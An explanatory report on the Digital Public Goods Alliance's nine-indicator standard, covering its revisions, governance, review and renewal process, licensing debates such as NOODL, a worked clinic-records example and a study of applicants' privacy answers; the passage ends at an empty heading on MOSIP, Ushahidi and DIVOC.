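# The Digital Public Goods Standard and its nine indicators

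## What the standard is, what it applies to and how it has changed

The Digital Public Goods Standard is a list of nine requirements, called indicators, for open software, data, content and AI systems. The Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA), an initiative endorsed by the United Nations Secretary-General, uses the standard to decide which of these count as digital public goods (DPGs). An applicant submits a "solution", the DPGA's word for the software, dataset, content collection or AI system under review. The solution must meet all nine indicators to qualify, and the DPGA then lists it in the public DPG Registry for one year.

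The term comes from economics, where a public good is something that nobody can stop others from using and that one person's use does not diminish. The Digital Public Goods Alliance notes that free and open-source software is the most common digital example. The idea reached UN policy through the Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. Amandeep Singh Gill, now the UN's envoy for digital technologies, supported the panel in 2018. In a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), he recalls the panel's discussions and writes that digital public goods were one answer to the question of how technology could serve humanity as a whole.

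The DPGA followed in 2019 on the panel's recommendation, according to the International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI, 2025), whose data the DPGA has recognised. The governments of Norway and Sierra Leone founded the DPGA with UNICEF, the UN children's agency, and iSPIRT, an Indian think tank for the software industry.

The definition dates from June 2020, when the Secretary-General published the *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*. As quoted in the DPGA's *Digital Public Goods Standard 1.0*, it covers open source software, open data, open AI models, open standards and open content, provided that they adhere to privacy and other applicable laws, standards and best practices, and "do no harm". Later DPGA versions also require the goods to help attain the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that UN member states adopted for 2030. The current version also replaces "AI models"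 with "AI systems". The DPGA takes an AI system to be the data, code and model together, so a model's weights alone do not qualify.

A ministry, a funder and a developer could apply this kind of definition to the same medical records system and disagree about whether it qualifies. Anyone can check a licence against a list, but "do no harm" has no obvious threshold, and "applicable laws" are hard to identify for software that any country may install. On its *Digital Public Goods Standard* page, the DPGA says the purpose of the nine indicators is "to maximise consensus" about whether a solution qualifies. It calls the indicators a baseline and applies them to a solution's design, not to local installations.

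| Indicator | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|
| 1. SDG relevance | A link between the solution and particular SDG targets |
| 2. Open licensing | A licence from the DPGA's approved list for that category |
| 3. Clear ownership | Public evidence of who owns the solution |
| 4. Platform independence | A workable open replacement for any closed component the solution needs |
| 5. Documentation | Enough written explanation for an outsider to use the solution |
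| 6. Mechanism for extracting data | A way to move non-personal data and content in or out in a non-proprietary format |
| 7. Adherence to privacy and applicable laws | A design that complies with the laws that apply to it |
| 8. Adherence to standards and best practices | The open standards and good-practice principles the solution follows |
| 9. Do no harm by design | Safeguards for personal data, against harmful content and against harassment |

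The amount of evidence required depends on the solution. Indicator 4 requires proof only if the solution has a closed component. The three parts of Indicator 9 apply only to solutions that handle personal data, handle content and let users interact, respectively. An applicant therefore has to provide much less evidence for a dataset of rainfall measurements than for a messaging app.

### What can apply, and what no longer can

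Applicants can submit software, datasets, content collections and AI systems. Software is the largest category and includes Apache Fineract, a platform for institutions that offer financial services to people without bank accounts. Datasets include Mozilla Common Voice, a multilingual collection of recorded speech. Content collections include Wikipedia and StoryWeaver, a library of children's storybooks in many languages. The DPGA began accepting AI systems in May 2025, as its chief technology officer Mirón Torres (2025) announced in *AI systems as digital public goods*. These systems must meet separate requirements for training data.

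The fifth item in the UN definition is open standards, which are published specifications, such as data formats, that let different systems exchange information. Under version 1.0, open standards could qualify as DPGs, and the registry once had a filter for them, which UNICEF's *What is a DPG* describes. The DPGA now states that it is "not actively evaluating specific standards" and says it recognises their importance through Indicator 8, which requires every DPG to follow relevant standards.

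The changelog up to version 1.1.6 doesn't record this change, so its date can only be estimated from other sources. *Assessing data infrastructure*, an independent blog post from February 2022, still treated standards as eligible. By May 2024, the DPGA's *DPG resources* for applicants covered evidence only for software, data, content and AI models. Dropping standards may have made little practical difference, because even in version 1.0 the DPGA named acceptable licences for software, content and data but none for standards, which left reviewers without a rule to apply under Indicator 2.

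The boundary between standards and data or content is not sharp. The registry lists Agrontology as data, although it is a vocabulary from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) that defines relations between agricultural concepts. *What datasets have been classified as Digital Public Goods?* (2024), a post on the same blog, argued that it is really a standard. The registry lists Creative Commons' legal tools, which are licence texts, as content. For IATI, the DPGA recognised the aid data, which more than 1,700 publishers issue in the format of the IATI Standard. The owner of a specification therefore has some reason to ask the DPGA whether the specification could qualify as data or content before giving up on recognition.

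### Revisions since 2020

The standard began as a list of 51 indicators that the DPGA used in a preliminary review of early-grade reading projects. The DPGA then reduced them to nine with the help of outside experts. It released version 1.0 on 15 September 2020, the first date in its *Changelog*.

Parts of that first text were weaker than the current requirements. Indicator 7 required a project only to "state that it complies" with relevant laws, and in October 2020 the Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA) weakened this further by adding the words "to the best of its knowledge". A later text, which the DPGA labelled version 1.1.4, requires the solution to be "designed and developed to comply". Another change in October 2020 made the standard stricter by adding removal to the steps that an owner must have in place for illegal content.

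The DPGA has made only one substantive deletion from the standard. In version 1.1.0, released on 9 November 2020, eight weeks after version 1.0, it removed item 9a, which dealt with governments that use a product "for illegitimate or political purposes". The item had required every project to have a strategy to anticipate such use, respond to it and limit the damage to privacy and freedom of expression. The DPGA gave no reason in the changelog. The deletion is consistent with the rule that reviewers judge design and not installations, since a government's abuse takes place in an installation. But a developer can design against abuse, and no other indicator took over the question. The remaining items moved up a letter, so "9a" now means data privacy and security, though in older commentary it may mean the deleted item.

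Later numbered releases were modest:

- Version 1.1.3 (December 2020) changed "open source licenses" to "open licenses", because the rule also covers data and content.
- Version 1.1.4 (January 2021) renamed two indicators and revised the application questions for Indicator 7.
- Version 1.1.5 (March 2023) extended Indicator 6 from data to content, so that the owner of a content collection must also consider how users can get material out.
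- Version 1.1.6 (July 2024) added an ownership question for datasets and content collections, and brought in new rules for changing the standard.

The DPGA started work on a larger revision, version 2, in March 2021 and opened a public workspace for it, *DPG Standard Version 2* (2021). The last edit to that page dates from April 2021, and no version 2 has been released.

Version 1.1.6 is the latest numbered version. The changelog dates it 1 July 2024, while the front page of the repository, the DPGA's *Digital Public Goods Standard* (2024), gives 4 September. The version number doesn't fully reflect the DPGA's current requirements. Since 1 September 2024, the DPGA has accepted data and content only if they are openly licensed in full. *Enhancing openness and usability of digital public goods* explains that owners of existing DPGs with mixed licences had to re-license or move the proprietary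 parts to keep their status. The DPGA then added requirements for AI systems in 2025, followed by six new privacy requirements in September 2025.

The DPGA numbers its releases by a variant of semantic versioning, a software convention in which the first digit changes when a release breaks something that used to work. A licensing rule that can make existing DPGs lose their status looks like that kind of change, yet the first digit is still 1. Applicants need the current application questions, and the date each DPG last passed review matters when comparing two of them. The DPGA accepts in its *DPG Application FAQs* that a solution may have passed at one time where a similar one would fail later.

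### Who may propose a change and who decides

Anyone may propose a change to the standard. The text is in a public repository on GitHub, a site for collaborative work on code and documents. A proposer either opens an issue describing a problem or edits the wording and submits the edit for acceptance. The DPGA also convenes expert groups, whose members serve in a personal capacity. Proposals from the public and from the expert groups go to the Standard Council, which guides the standard's development.

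The length of the public comment period depends on the size of the proposed change. Under the DPGA's *Digital Public Goods Standard Governance*, a minor wording fix gets one week and a major change to an indicator gets three weeks. A fundamental change, which affects the standard's purpose or scope, gets four weeks and needs approval from the DPGA's chief executive before comment opens. The Council then reviews the comments and decides by consensus or, if it cannot agree, by a supermajority vote.

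All the Council's members are staff of the DPGA Secretariat. Its core consists of the chief operations officer, the chief technology officer and the standards lead, and other staff attend as observers. The DPGA says this keeps the standard neutral. That argument has some merit, because the owners of solutions have the strongest motive to take part and would be voting on their own entry requirements. But the DPGA has also adopted the OpenStand principles, a 2012 statement by five internet and engineering bodies on how to develop open standards. One principle is balance, meaning that no single person, company or interest group exclusively dominates the work. A council drawn from one employer is hard to reconcile with that principle, however open the comment periods are. Outsiders can comment but not vote, and an appeal against a Council decision goes back to the Council for a justification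 and then to the chief executive.

The 2025 privacy requirements, for example, began as recommendations that an expert group started drawing up in April 2024. The DPGA ran the group with the Open Knowledge Foundation, a non-profit that promotes open data. The Council then "reviewed and adapted" the recommendations (Digital Public Goods Alliance, 2025) before they became questions on the form.

The Council has no control over some parts of the standard. The DPGA relies on other organisations to define what counts as an open licence, using the Open Source Initiative for software, Creative Commons for content and Open Data Commons (a project of the Open Knowledge Foundation) for data.

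### From application to renewal

An applicant can start with an online eligibility test, which takes about five minutes and gives a first indication of whether the solution could pass. The application form then has questions under each of the nine indicators. The DPGA's *Submission Guide* now restricts the form to an authorised representative of the owner, but in 2021 the DPGA also drew candidates from partners' databases, according to the older front page of its repository, *DPG Standard* (2021). The answers become public, with no copyright restrictions, while the applicant's name and contact details stay private.

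Preparation can take substantial work. *DG's Open Contracting Portal Designated as a Digital Public Good* describes how Development Gateway, a non-profit that builds data tools, prepared its procurement portal for Makueni, a county in Kenya. Before the portal could qualify, staff updated the privacy documents, rechecked their assumptions about how it managed user data and built a dedicated website.

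Two reviewers assess each application against the version of the standard in force when the applicant created the application. Both belong to the DPGA's team, although one has the title "external reviewer" in the DPGA's *DPG Review Policy*. The external reviewer asks the applicant for clarifications, and the other reviewer consults specialists where an indicator requires it. Both work mainly from what the applicant reports. The DPGA writes in its FAQs, "We depend on self-reporting by all applicants", and discourages repeated rounds of questions. It rejects an application if a clarification is unclear or incomplete, and does so automatically if the applicant misses a deadline.

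The two possible results are "DPG" and "Ineligible", and failing any one indicator leads to "Ineligible". Applicants cannot reopen a rejected application, but they can fix the problem and submit a new one. The DPGA describes its decisions as final, though it invites owners to write in if they think the reviewers made a mistake.

The DPGA tries to finish reviewing an application within 30 days of submission. Its review policy allows four to eight weeks, or longer when there is a backlog. In its FAQs it declines to give a figure, partly because some awards and grants require DPG status, which can bring a rush of applications. An owner with a grant deadline would be wise to allow two months or more.

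After approval, the solution appears on the registry, and its owner may use the DPG name and badge. Recognition lasts one year from the end of the review. Sixty days before it expires, the DPGA's system creates a renewal application from the previous answers. If the owner does nothing, the system submits those answers for review against the latest version of the standard, so the listing can be renewed without the owner's involvement if the reviewers have no questions. If the solution no longer meets the standard, or the owner does not answer the reviewers, the DPGA marks the entry "Expired" and removes it from the registry. The policy lists only two conditions that must hold at all times, an approved open licence and relevance to the SDGs. Outsiders can also challenge a listing, but the review team makes the final decision.

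It is unclear how regularly DPGs are renewed. The monthly counts in the DPGA's *2025 DPG Ecosystem Report* add up to 48 renewals for the year. At the end of 2025 the registry held "well over 220" solutions, about 50 of them newly recognized that year. Under a strict one-year rule, the other 170 or so should all have renewed during 2025. Either the monthly counts are incomplete or a large share of the registry was overdue for renewal. The date of a particular DPG's last completed review is therefore worth checking.

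### How many there are

The DPGA's home page, *Unlocking the potential of open-source to drive real-world impact*, showed 259 digital public goods and 60 member organisations in November 2026. The four category counts come from filtered views of the DPGA's *DPG Registry* on different days, so they may not add up to 259.

| Category | Recognised | Registry total at the time | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
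| Software | 208 | 259 | 24 November 2026 |
| Data | 30 | 257 | 7 November 2026 |
| Content collections | 20 | 259 | 24 November 2026 |
| AI systems | 3 | 243 | July 2026 |

About four in five DPGs are software. The three AI systems are so recent that the rector of the United Nations University, in another foreword to the report by Stinckwich and colleagues, still puts the number at zero. One AI system on the registry in November was the Biomass Prediction Model, which uses satellite images to estimate the carbon stored in forests.

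*About Digital Public Goods* reports that the DPGA recognised 46 new solutions in 2025, a quarter more than in 2024. It also lists 234 applications "this year", but that figure covers a different period, so the two numbers can't be used to calculate an acceptance rate.

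## Indicators 1 to 6, on relevance, openness and reuse

The first six indicators cover what a solution is for, whether outsiders may legally use it, and whether they could run it, change it and get data out of it. Software, data and content must meet the same six requirements but need different evidence. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Open Software Guide*, an undated handbook for applicants, names Indicator 4, platform independence, as the one "where most apps fail". It doesn't rank the others, so applicants have to infer the other weak points from the evidence that reviewers reject.

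### Indicator 1: relevance to the SDGs

The applicant must explain how the solution advances specific SDG targets, the numbered aims under each of the 17 goals. The Digital Public Goods Alliance asks applicants to list only the most relevant goals, with an explanation for each, and applies the same rule to software, data and content. A sample answer in the Alliance's *Open Content Guide* links a library of lessons to target 4.1, on free primary and secondary education, and target 4.6, on universal literacy and numeracy. Applicants can support the explanation with a blog post, a news story or a mission statement, even if it doesn't mention the SDGs.

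A plausible link to an SDG is enough, because the indicator covers relevance, not results. The DPGA's early list of 51 indicators included one on whether a solution was in use in several countries, but *Assessing data infrastructure* notes that it was dropped when the list was cut to nine. Software with no users can therefore pass. The obvious mistake is to name a goal but no target. The DPGA's sample answer for software does this, citing only SDG 3 on health, so the sample for content is the better model.

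### Indicator 2: an approved open licence

The applicant must provide a link to a public page that explicitly names an approved licence. Under the standard, the approved licences differ by category. For software, the Digital Public Goods Alliance suggests putting the licence in the top folder of the code repository and in the website's footer.

| Category | Approved licences | Licences that bar commercial use | Licences that bar adaptation |
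|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Any licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, such as MIT, Apache 2.0 or the GPL | Refused | Refused |
| Data | Licences that conform to the Open Definition: CC0, CC BY, CC BY-SA, PDDL, ODC-By, ODbL and some government licences | Refused | Refused |
| Content | Creative Commons: CC0, CC BY and CC BY-SA preferred, CC BY-NC and CC BY-NC-SA allowed | Accepted | Refused |

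In Creative Commons license names, BY means users must credit the author, and SA ("share-alike") means they must release adaptations under the same terms. NC bars commercial use and ND bars adaptation. With CC0, the author gives up all rights. PDDL, ODC-By and ODbL are the Open Data Commons equivalents of CC0, BY and BY-SA.

*Licensing within the Digital Public Goods Standard*, an early DPGA post, explains these choices. The DPGA rejected ND licences because they forbid even translation, which would make a children's book of little use outside its original language. It accepted NC licences because many people can still benefit from material that nobody may sell, and because owners who have invested heavily in content are more willing to share it on those terms. This was a deliberate departure from the Open Definition. Open Knowledge's *Non-Conformant Licenses* classes both NC and ND licences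 as not open, and it excludes NC licences because they discriminate against commerce as a field of endeavour.

The DPGA's guidance on NC licences is partly inconsistent. The early post extends the concession to "content and data", but the standard's text refers data owners to the Open Definition's list, which includes no NC licences. A data owner should therefore assume that an NC licence disqualifies the dataset. The standard's text accepts NC licences for content, but *The DPG Defence Playbook* (Gimpel and Ayodeji, 2026), a DPGA guide to protecting open resources from AI companies, measures both content and data against the Open Definition. The owner of an NC collection may therefore want to ask the DPGA before applying.

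Many countries have written their own open licences for government data, and the Open Knowledge Foundation has not approved all of them. Open Knowledge's *Conformant Licenses* includes versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the UK's Open Government Licence and version 2.0 of Canada's federal licence, but not Canada's version 1.0. Several Canadian provinces also have their own licences, but only some conform. A ministry can avoid this problem by using CC BY.

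A dataset or collection can also fail because one part of it carries the wrong licence. Taneja (2024), in *Enhancing the Openness and Usability of Digital Public Goods*, explains that the DPGA ruled out mixed licences in 2024 because users might not notice that part of a DPG is closed and so infringe its licence by accident. The whole dataset or collection must also be available from a single location, such as one web address. Under the same rule, owners may now require a login, registration or an API key (a code that identifies a program requesting data), and may limit the rate of requests, provided that they don't discriminate between users. Taneja expected this change to let in some solutions that the DPGA had previously rejected. Owners still may not charge for the only copy, or turn users away because of what they say they intend to do.

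For software, the licence requirement covers only the generic product. If that product has a permissive licence such as Apache, a contractor can build a closed national version from it. Under the GPL, anyone who distributes an adapted version must license it the same way. A government that wants to be able to change contractors should therefore also check the licence on its own version.

### The dispute over NOODL

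The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) sets different terms for different users. Users in high-income countries must share benefits with the community that supplied the data, so a listed American company owes more than a researcher in Nairobi. Gimpel and Ayodeji say the licence fails the Open Definition and therefore the standard.

The Open Definition forbids discrimination against persons or groups. A licence may require everyone to credit the source, for example, but it can't impose a requirement only on people in certain countries. Open Knowledge classed a now-discontinued Creative Commons licence for developing nations as non-conformant on this ground.

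Supporters of the NOODL licence argue that equal terms produce unequal results when users differ greatly in power. The Open Definition dates from 2005, before AI companies collected web data on a large scale. Gimpel and Ayodeji write that it now allows the organisations with the most resources to take the most and give nothing back, while the communities that created the data gain little. They quote Melissa Omino, who co-created NOODL and calls it "not a retreat from openness, but a more honest version of it". In her view, communities should not have to trust that others will give something back later.

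The main argument for the present rule is legal certainty. In its early post on licensing, the DPGA argued that new licences often serve one narrow purpose and confuse people who want to reuse the material. Under NOODL, a research project with partners in Kenya and Germany would have to work out what each partner owed. Combining datasets would also be harder. Share-alike licences such as CC BY-SA forbid extra conditions on adapted material, so a user probably couldn't merge NOODL data into a CC BY-SA dataset and publish the result.

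These drawbacks are real, but they don't fully explain the DPGA's position. The DPGA already accepts NC licences for content, although they also fail the Open Definition, because doing so persuades more owners to share. Communities that would release recordings of their language only under NOODL could make the same argument. The practical difference is that NC licences are widely known and have a respected steward in Creative Commons. NOODL might gain both wide recognition and a respected steward over time.

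In *Navigating the Paradox of Open* (July 2026), Gimpel acknowledged that openness can favour well-resourced actors over historically disadvantaged communities, but ruled out retreating from it. For now, a community has to choose between using the NOODL licence and being recognised as a digital public good. It could publish a second copy under an approved licence, but the companies that NOODL is meant to bind could take that copy instead. The DPGA also accepts machine-readable notices asking AI companies not to collect the data, though these notices are not binding by themselves.

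### Indicator 3: clear ownership

The applicant must link to public evidence of who owns the solution, such as a copyright notice, a trademark record, terms of service or a web page naming the owner. The owner can be an individual or an organisation. If the owner belongs to a larger body, the DPGA advises explaining the connection on the website.

The evidence rules make clear that the ownership requirement covers the solution itself, although the official wording, "assets that the digital public good produces", could suggest the reports or records that users create with it. The DPGA gives accountability as the reason for the requirement. Ownership also supports Indicator 2, because only the rights holder can grant a licence.

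For software, naming the owner in the repository's README and licence is usually enough to show ownership. An application is weak if the licence names a developer, the website names a charity and nothing explains how the two are related. Datasets and content collections can have hundreds of contributors, so it is harder to show that the applicant had the right to license all of the material. The Digital Public Goods Alliance therefore has a separate ownership question for them.

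### Indicator 4: platform independence

An open licence is of little use if the software won't run without a closed product. Indicator 4 therefore covers mandatory dependencies, the components without which a solution does not work. The test has two questions:

1. Does a mandatory dependency restrict users more than the solution's own licence does?
2. If so, can a working open alternative replace it without significant changes to the core product?

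A solution fails only if the answer to question 1 is yes and the answer to question 2 is no. The DPGA interprets "without significant changes" as minimal changes to configuration and no major overhaul of the whole solution. Many cases lie between those two descriptions, so reviewers have to use their judgement.

A closed component that the software can't work without needs an open alternative, even if it is free. UNICEF's *Platform Independence* gives the example of a mobile app under the GPL that uses Google's Firebase for storage, sign-in and analytics. Firebase has a free tier, but the app can't work without Google's closed components, so the developer must offer an open alternative for all three functions. UNICEF also rejects designs built around AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs code in response to events. It allows Amazon's S3 file storage because open products such as Ceph accept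 the same commands, and an app can switch to them without major changes to its code.

Publicly readable source code isn't enough either. Since October 2018, the database MongoDB has used the Server Side Public License, which the Open Source Initiative has not approved. The DPGA still accepts MongoDB versions from before the change and versions of the search engine Elasticsearch below 7.11, so applicants need to check the licence of the exact version they use. The DPGA sees no adequate open alternative to Unity, an engine for games and simulations, and warns that solutions built on Unity will most likely fail.

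The DPGA warns applicants that answering "No" to the question about closed dependencies is not enough to meet the indicator. It recommends attaching a software bill of materials, which lists every component and its version. GitHub can generate one automatically.

Datasets and content collections seldom have this problem. Anyone can open a table in CSV, a plain-text format, with free software. But a collection of lessons that opens only in one company's app would have to pass the same two-question test.

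### A worked example: clinic records

ClinicBook, an invented example, is a records system for rural clinics that a non-profit publishes under the Apache 2.0 licence. It stores records in Oracle Database, a proprietary product, and uses Google Maps, a paid service, to show which clinic is nearest to a patient's village.

| Part of ClinicBook | Result as submitted | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Its own code | Passes Indicator 2, because the Open Source Initiative has approved Apache 2.0 | None needed |
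| Oracle Database | Fails Indicator 4 if the code relies on features that only Oracle has | Support PostgreSQL, an open database |
| Google Maps | Fails Indicator 4 if staff cannot register a patient without the map | Make the map optional, or use open map software and data |

The database is mandatory, since ClinicBook can't store a record without it, and Oracle's licence restricts users more than Apache 2.0 does. The result therefore depends on question 2. UNICEF's *Cloud usage* warns without qualification that a proprietary database makes an application platform-dependent. The DPGA's wording is more lenient. If the developers had used only standard database commands, and a clinic could switch to PostgreSQL by changing a few settings, they could document this and pass. If they had written hundreds of procedures in Oracle's own language, ClinicBook would fail because replacing the database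 would mean rewriting much of the product.

The DPGA's advice on MongoDB gives three fixes, any one of which is enough. The developers could rewrite the code for PostgreSQL, add an abstraction layer that translates between ClinicBook and whichever database a clinic chooses, or publish a patch in the repository that demonstrates the switch, with instructions. Clinics may still pay a cloud company to host PostgreSQL, because the restriction applies to the component, not the hosting.

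If ClinicBook works with the map switched off, the map isn't a mandatory dependency, and the developers only have to show this, not replace the map. Otherwise, UNICEF suggests Leaflet, an open program for displaying maps. Leaflet doesn't supply map data, so ClinicBook would also need open data, such as OpenStreetMap. If ClinicBook relied on Google to find addresses or calculate distances, it would need open replacements for those functions too.

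### Indicator 5: documentation

Under Indicator 5, an outsider must be able to use, deploy and modify the solution from its documents. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Documentation* gives separate guidance for each category:

- **Software** needs instructions for installing it, deploying it and making a modified copy, plus any context that a developer or user would need.
- **Data** needs a description of every field, how the owner collected the data and how to interpret it. The DPGA also recommends explaining codes, such as 999 for a missing value, and giving each version its own identifier.
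- **Content** needs a list of the apps, software or hardware required to open it, with instructions for use.

AI systems have additional documentation requirements for their data, model and risks.

In its *Open Software Guide*, the DPGA asks for software documentation that "a lay person" could follow, but its newer guidance is for a technical reader who doesn't know the software. The second is more realistic for something like ClinicBook, since few lay people could set up a database server. A sensible check before applying is to have a developer outside the team try to get the software running from the instructions.

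Reviewers can reject good documentation for practical reasons. According to the guide, they do not accept files on Google Drive from software applicants. They also accept only English, because the DPGA lacks the expertise to assess other languages. A team in Senegal with thorough French manuals would therefore have to translate them, even if all its users read French.

### Indicator 6: getting data in and out

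If a solution holds data that isn't personally identifiable information (PII), users must be able to extract or import that data in a non-proprietary format, and the applicant has to describe how. The DPGA accepts common formats such as CSV, XML and JSON, and also an API, which lets other programs request data. For a dataset, the download itself may be enough. The owner of a content collection has to show how users can export the material in an open format. An export that only one company's program can read would not qualify, nor would a promise to add an export feature later.

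The official wording is "extracting or importing", so one direction appears to be enough. A system that imports data but cannot export it would satisfy that wording. But the main benefit of the requirement is that users can switch to another system, so buyers should ask specifically about export.

Indicator 6 excludes personal data, which limits its protection further. ClinicBook could pass by exporting its list of clinics, medicine stocks and monthly patient totals, even though a clinic moving to another system would mainly need its patient records. The exclusion avoids pressure to make sensitive records easy to copy, and Indicators 7 and 9 cover their protection. But a health ministry can't infer from a pass on Indicator 6 that it could transfer its patients' histories to another product.

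### How well the six indicators suit data

IATI's aid data, which the DPGA recognised in December 2025, raises almost the opposite problems from ClinicBook. Users can work with the files without installing the publisher's database, so platform independence matters less. Licensing and ownership matter more, because the whole dataset must be open and its contents come from many organisations, including governments, UN agencies and charities. In its announcement, IATI reports that the data met every requirement but does not explain how the DPGA assessed individual publishers' rights.

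IATI also says recognition shows that its data meets "the highest global expectations". That overstates the result, since the Digital Public Goods Alliance calls its requirements a baseline. Someone using the data to track spending on schools would want to know whether the figures are accurate, complete and up to date. The six indicators require the owner to document the fields and the collection method, but they set no minimum for accuracy, coverage or frequency of updates.

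In *Assessing data infrastructure* (February 2022), Leigh Dodds, who had worked on certifying open data at the Open Data Institute, argued that a single set of criteria for data, code, AI models and content loses important detail. Dodds did find the detailed application questions useful as prompts for reflection. The institute had found it hard to write common criteria even for datasets alone. Common criteria tend to end in phrases like "appropriate best practices", which a reviewer can't assess without knowing how people in the relevant field collect and publish data. Dodds would have preferred separate criteria for each type of resource, with references to existing tests such as those for the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable.

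The registry at the time partly supported this criticism. Only 8 of its 87 recognised goods were in the data category, and Dodds noted that several of those were really APIs or services. The DPGA has since partly addressed the criticism through separate documentation guidance for each category and the 2024 licensing rule for data and content.

It has not answered Dodds's other main objection, which concerned sustainability. One of the original 51 indicators covered whether a solution had income to support its continued development. None of the nine current indicators covers this, although a dataset can lose much of its value within a year if nobody pays to update it. A funder or ministry that plans to depend on a dataset has to ask its owner directly about future funding.

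## Indicators 7 to 9, on law, good practice and harm

The last three indicators concern whether a solution is lawful, well designed and safe for its users. The evidence is mostly the applicant's own description of policies and safeguards.

### Indicator 7: privacy and other applicable laws

Developers must design the solution to comply with privacy law and any other law that applies to it. If the solution collects personally identifiable information (PII), the applicant must link to a privacy policy, terms of service or similar legal documents. The Digital Public Goods Alliance also encourages applicants to list the laws the solution complies with, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act.

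The indicator covers more than privacy. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's 2023 application form required the list of laws, and several of the examples it gave were disability laws. An applicant whose software meets accessibility rules should therefore mention them under this indicator.

The DPGA limits the list to "the relevant jurisdiction" but doesn't say which jurisdiction that is. A sensible answer would cover the countries where the owner operates or knows of users, then describe the features that help other adopters follow their own laws. A privacy policy shows a reviewer what the owner has promised, but not whether the software works as promised or whether a court would find it lawful.

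### Indicator 8: standards and best practices

The applicant must list the open standards, best practices and principles that the solution follows, with links where possible. One example in the standard's text is the Principles for Digital Development, guidelines for technology projects in international development. The 2023 form also required applicants to show that the solution complied, for instance by linking to a validator, a program that checks whether files or messages conform to a specification. Such a link is still the best evidence, because anyone can repeat the check.

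The Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026) calls its standard a "meta-standard" because this indicator brings in other organisations' rules. However, the applicant chooses which rules to cite, so two medical records systems could both pass even if only one supported FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data. A ministry that needs to connect clinics to hospitals should check that a system supports the standard its hospitals use.

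### Indicator 9: do no harm by design

Indicator 9 has three parts, and an applicant answers only those that apply.

| Part | Applies if the solution | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9a. Data privacy and security | Collects, stores or distributes PII | A list of the types of data, and the steps taken to protect the data and prevent harm |
| 9b. Inappropriate and illegal content | Collects, stores or distributes content | Policies for identifying such content, and processes for detecting, moderating, reporting and removing it |
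| 9c. Protection from harassment | Lets users interact | Ways for people to protect themselves, with links to policies such as a code of conduct |

The standard's text applies 9a to solutions that "collect, store and distribute" personal data, which could suggest that a solution has to do all three. The current guidance uses the broader "or", and applicants should follow that.

Indicator 9b lists child sexual abuse material as an example of illegal content, and the 2023 form also required the average time the owner took to assess or act on a report. Indicator 9c covers contributors as well as users, so an open-source project with a public forum for its developers may need a code of conduct even if the software has no chat function. It also requires systems for the safety of underage users, so a code of conduct alone would be a weak answer for a messaging app that children use.

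For all three parts, the evidence is a description of policies and processes. The DPGA doesn't require figures on how much abusive content moderators miss, for example, so a platform with a good policy and too few moderators could pass.

ClinicBook, the invented records system for rural clinics, holds patients' names, phone numbers, home villages and diagnoses, and its developers would have to list all of these under 9a. They would do better to explain that receptionists can see appointments but not diagnoses, that the software encrypts records on the clinic's server, and that it logs each time someone opens a record than to write only that the software follows industry best practice. They should link each claim to the relevant documentation.

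### Design, not deployment

The Digital Public Goods Alliance assesses only "the design of the core solution". Its reviewers could therefore consider whether ClinicBook gives each nurse a separate account, but they would not learn whether the nurses at one clinic share a password, whether a ministry has turned off encryption, or whether anyone has told patients what happens to their records.

The design-only rule makes the DPGA's task manageable. In a pilot study of just 18 software DPGs, the Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026) counted 244 active deployments in 103 countries. Nearly 40% were still in the pilot or implementation phase, so their privacy arrangements could change after any inspection. The DPGA also found that adopters often don't report deployments to the software's owner, so an owner who discovers a security flaw may be unable to warn everyone who runs the software.

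Taneja, Stabilito and Illavarasan (2026), who work for the DPGA and the UN, present the Universal DPI Safeguards Framework as the answer to deployment risks. It is a UN set of 300 recommendations for authorities responsible for digital public infrastructure (DPI), meaning shared systems such as national ID and payments. They say the Digital Public Goods Standard sets requirements for the product, while the framework helps countries protect people throughout the life of the whole system. A ministry could use the framework as a checklist, but a product's listing as a DPG doesn't show that any country using it has followed the recommendations.

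Design can be hard to separate from deployment. A clinic decides how long to keep its records, but it can't delete them properly if the developers never built a way to do so. Default settings matter too, since many small clinics will never change them. Developers therefore share responsibility for privacy with adopters.

### How approved solutions answered the privacy question

Gopi, Maddi and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Requirements and Realities of Digital Public Goods*, examined whether the DPGA's review selected solutions that protect privacy. They studied the questionnaire used before the 2025 revision, in which the main item under 9a was a single open question about how the solution ensured privacy and security.

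The researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, collected the answers submitted for all 167 recognised solutions on 12 May 2023. They analysed the answers for the 101 solutions declared to collect personal data. The lead researcher labelled 50 answers to develop a set of codes, taking some from existing privacy frameworks and others from the answers. After refining the codes together, two researchers independently labelled the other 51 answers and agreed 87% of the time. This figure is not corrected for chance agreement. They settled their disagreements by discussion.

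| Finding | Share of the 101 solutions |
|---|---|
| Answer relied mainly on security or regulatory measures | 50% |
| Answer was too unspecific about how the solution protected data | 40% |
| Answer addressed privacy by design, at least in part | About 25% |
| Answer passed responsibility to adopters | 17% |
| Applicant supplied no supporting documents, or only expired links | Over 50% |
| Applicant supplied security or privacy documentation | About 16% |

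One answer could receive several codes, so the shares don't add up to 100%. "Unspecific" meant that an applicant used a term such as "anonymization" without explaining how the solution applied it. Most applicants who supplied documents, but no security or privacy documentation, sent privacy policies, cookie policies or compliance papers.

The 50% figure matters because security is only one part of privacy. Encryption can keep outsiders from reading a database, but it doesn't stop an app from collecting more data than it needs or an authorised official from misusing it. Some security answers were also poor. One approved applicant cited "SHA-512 encryption", but SHA-512 is a hash function, which produces a fixed-length fingerprint of data rather than encrypting it.

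Gopi and colleagues also checked the answers against eight elements common to five privacy frameworks, including the GDPR's principles and a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Security safeguards appeared in 55% of answers and efforts to comply with regulations in 33%. Only 17% covered notice and consent, and about 10% described giving users a choice over how the solution handled their data. Few solutions let users delete their data on request.

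These results are strong evidence about the review, because all 101 answers had passed it. They are weaker evidence about the software, since a team that handles privacy carefully in its software can still fill in a form badly. The researchers also had no access to rejected applications, so they couldn't tell how many worse answers the DPGA had turned away.

### MOSIP, Ushahidi and DIVOC

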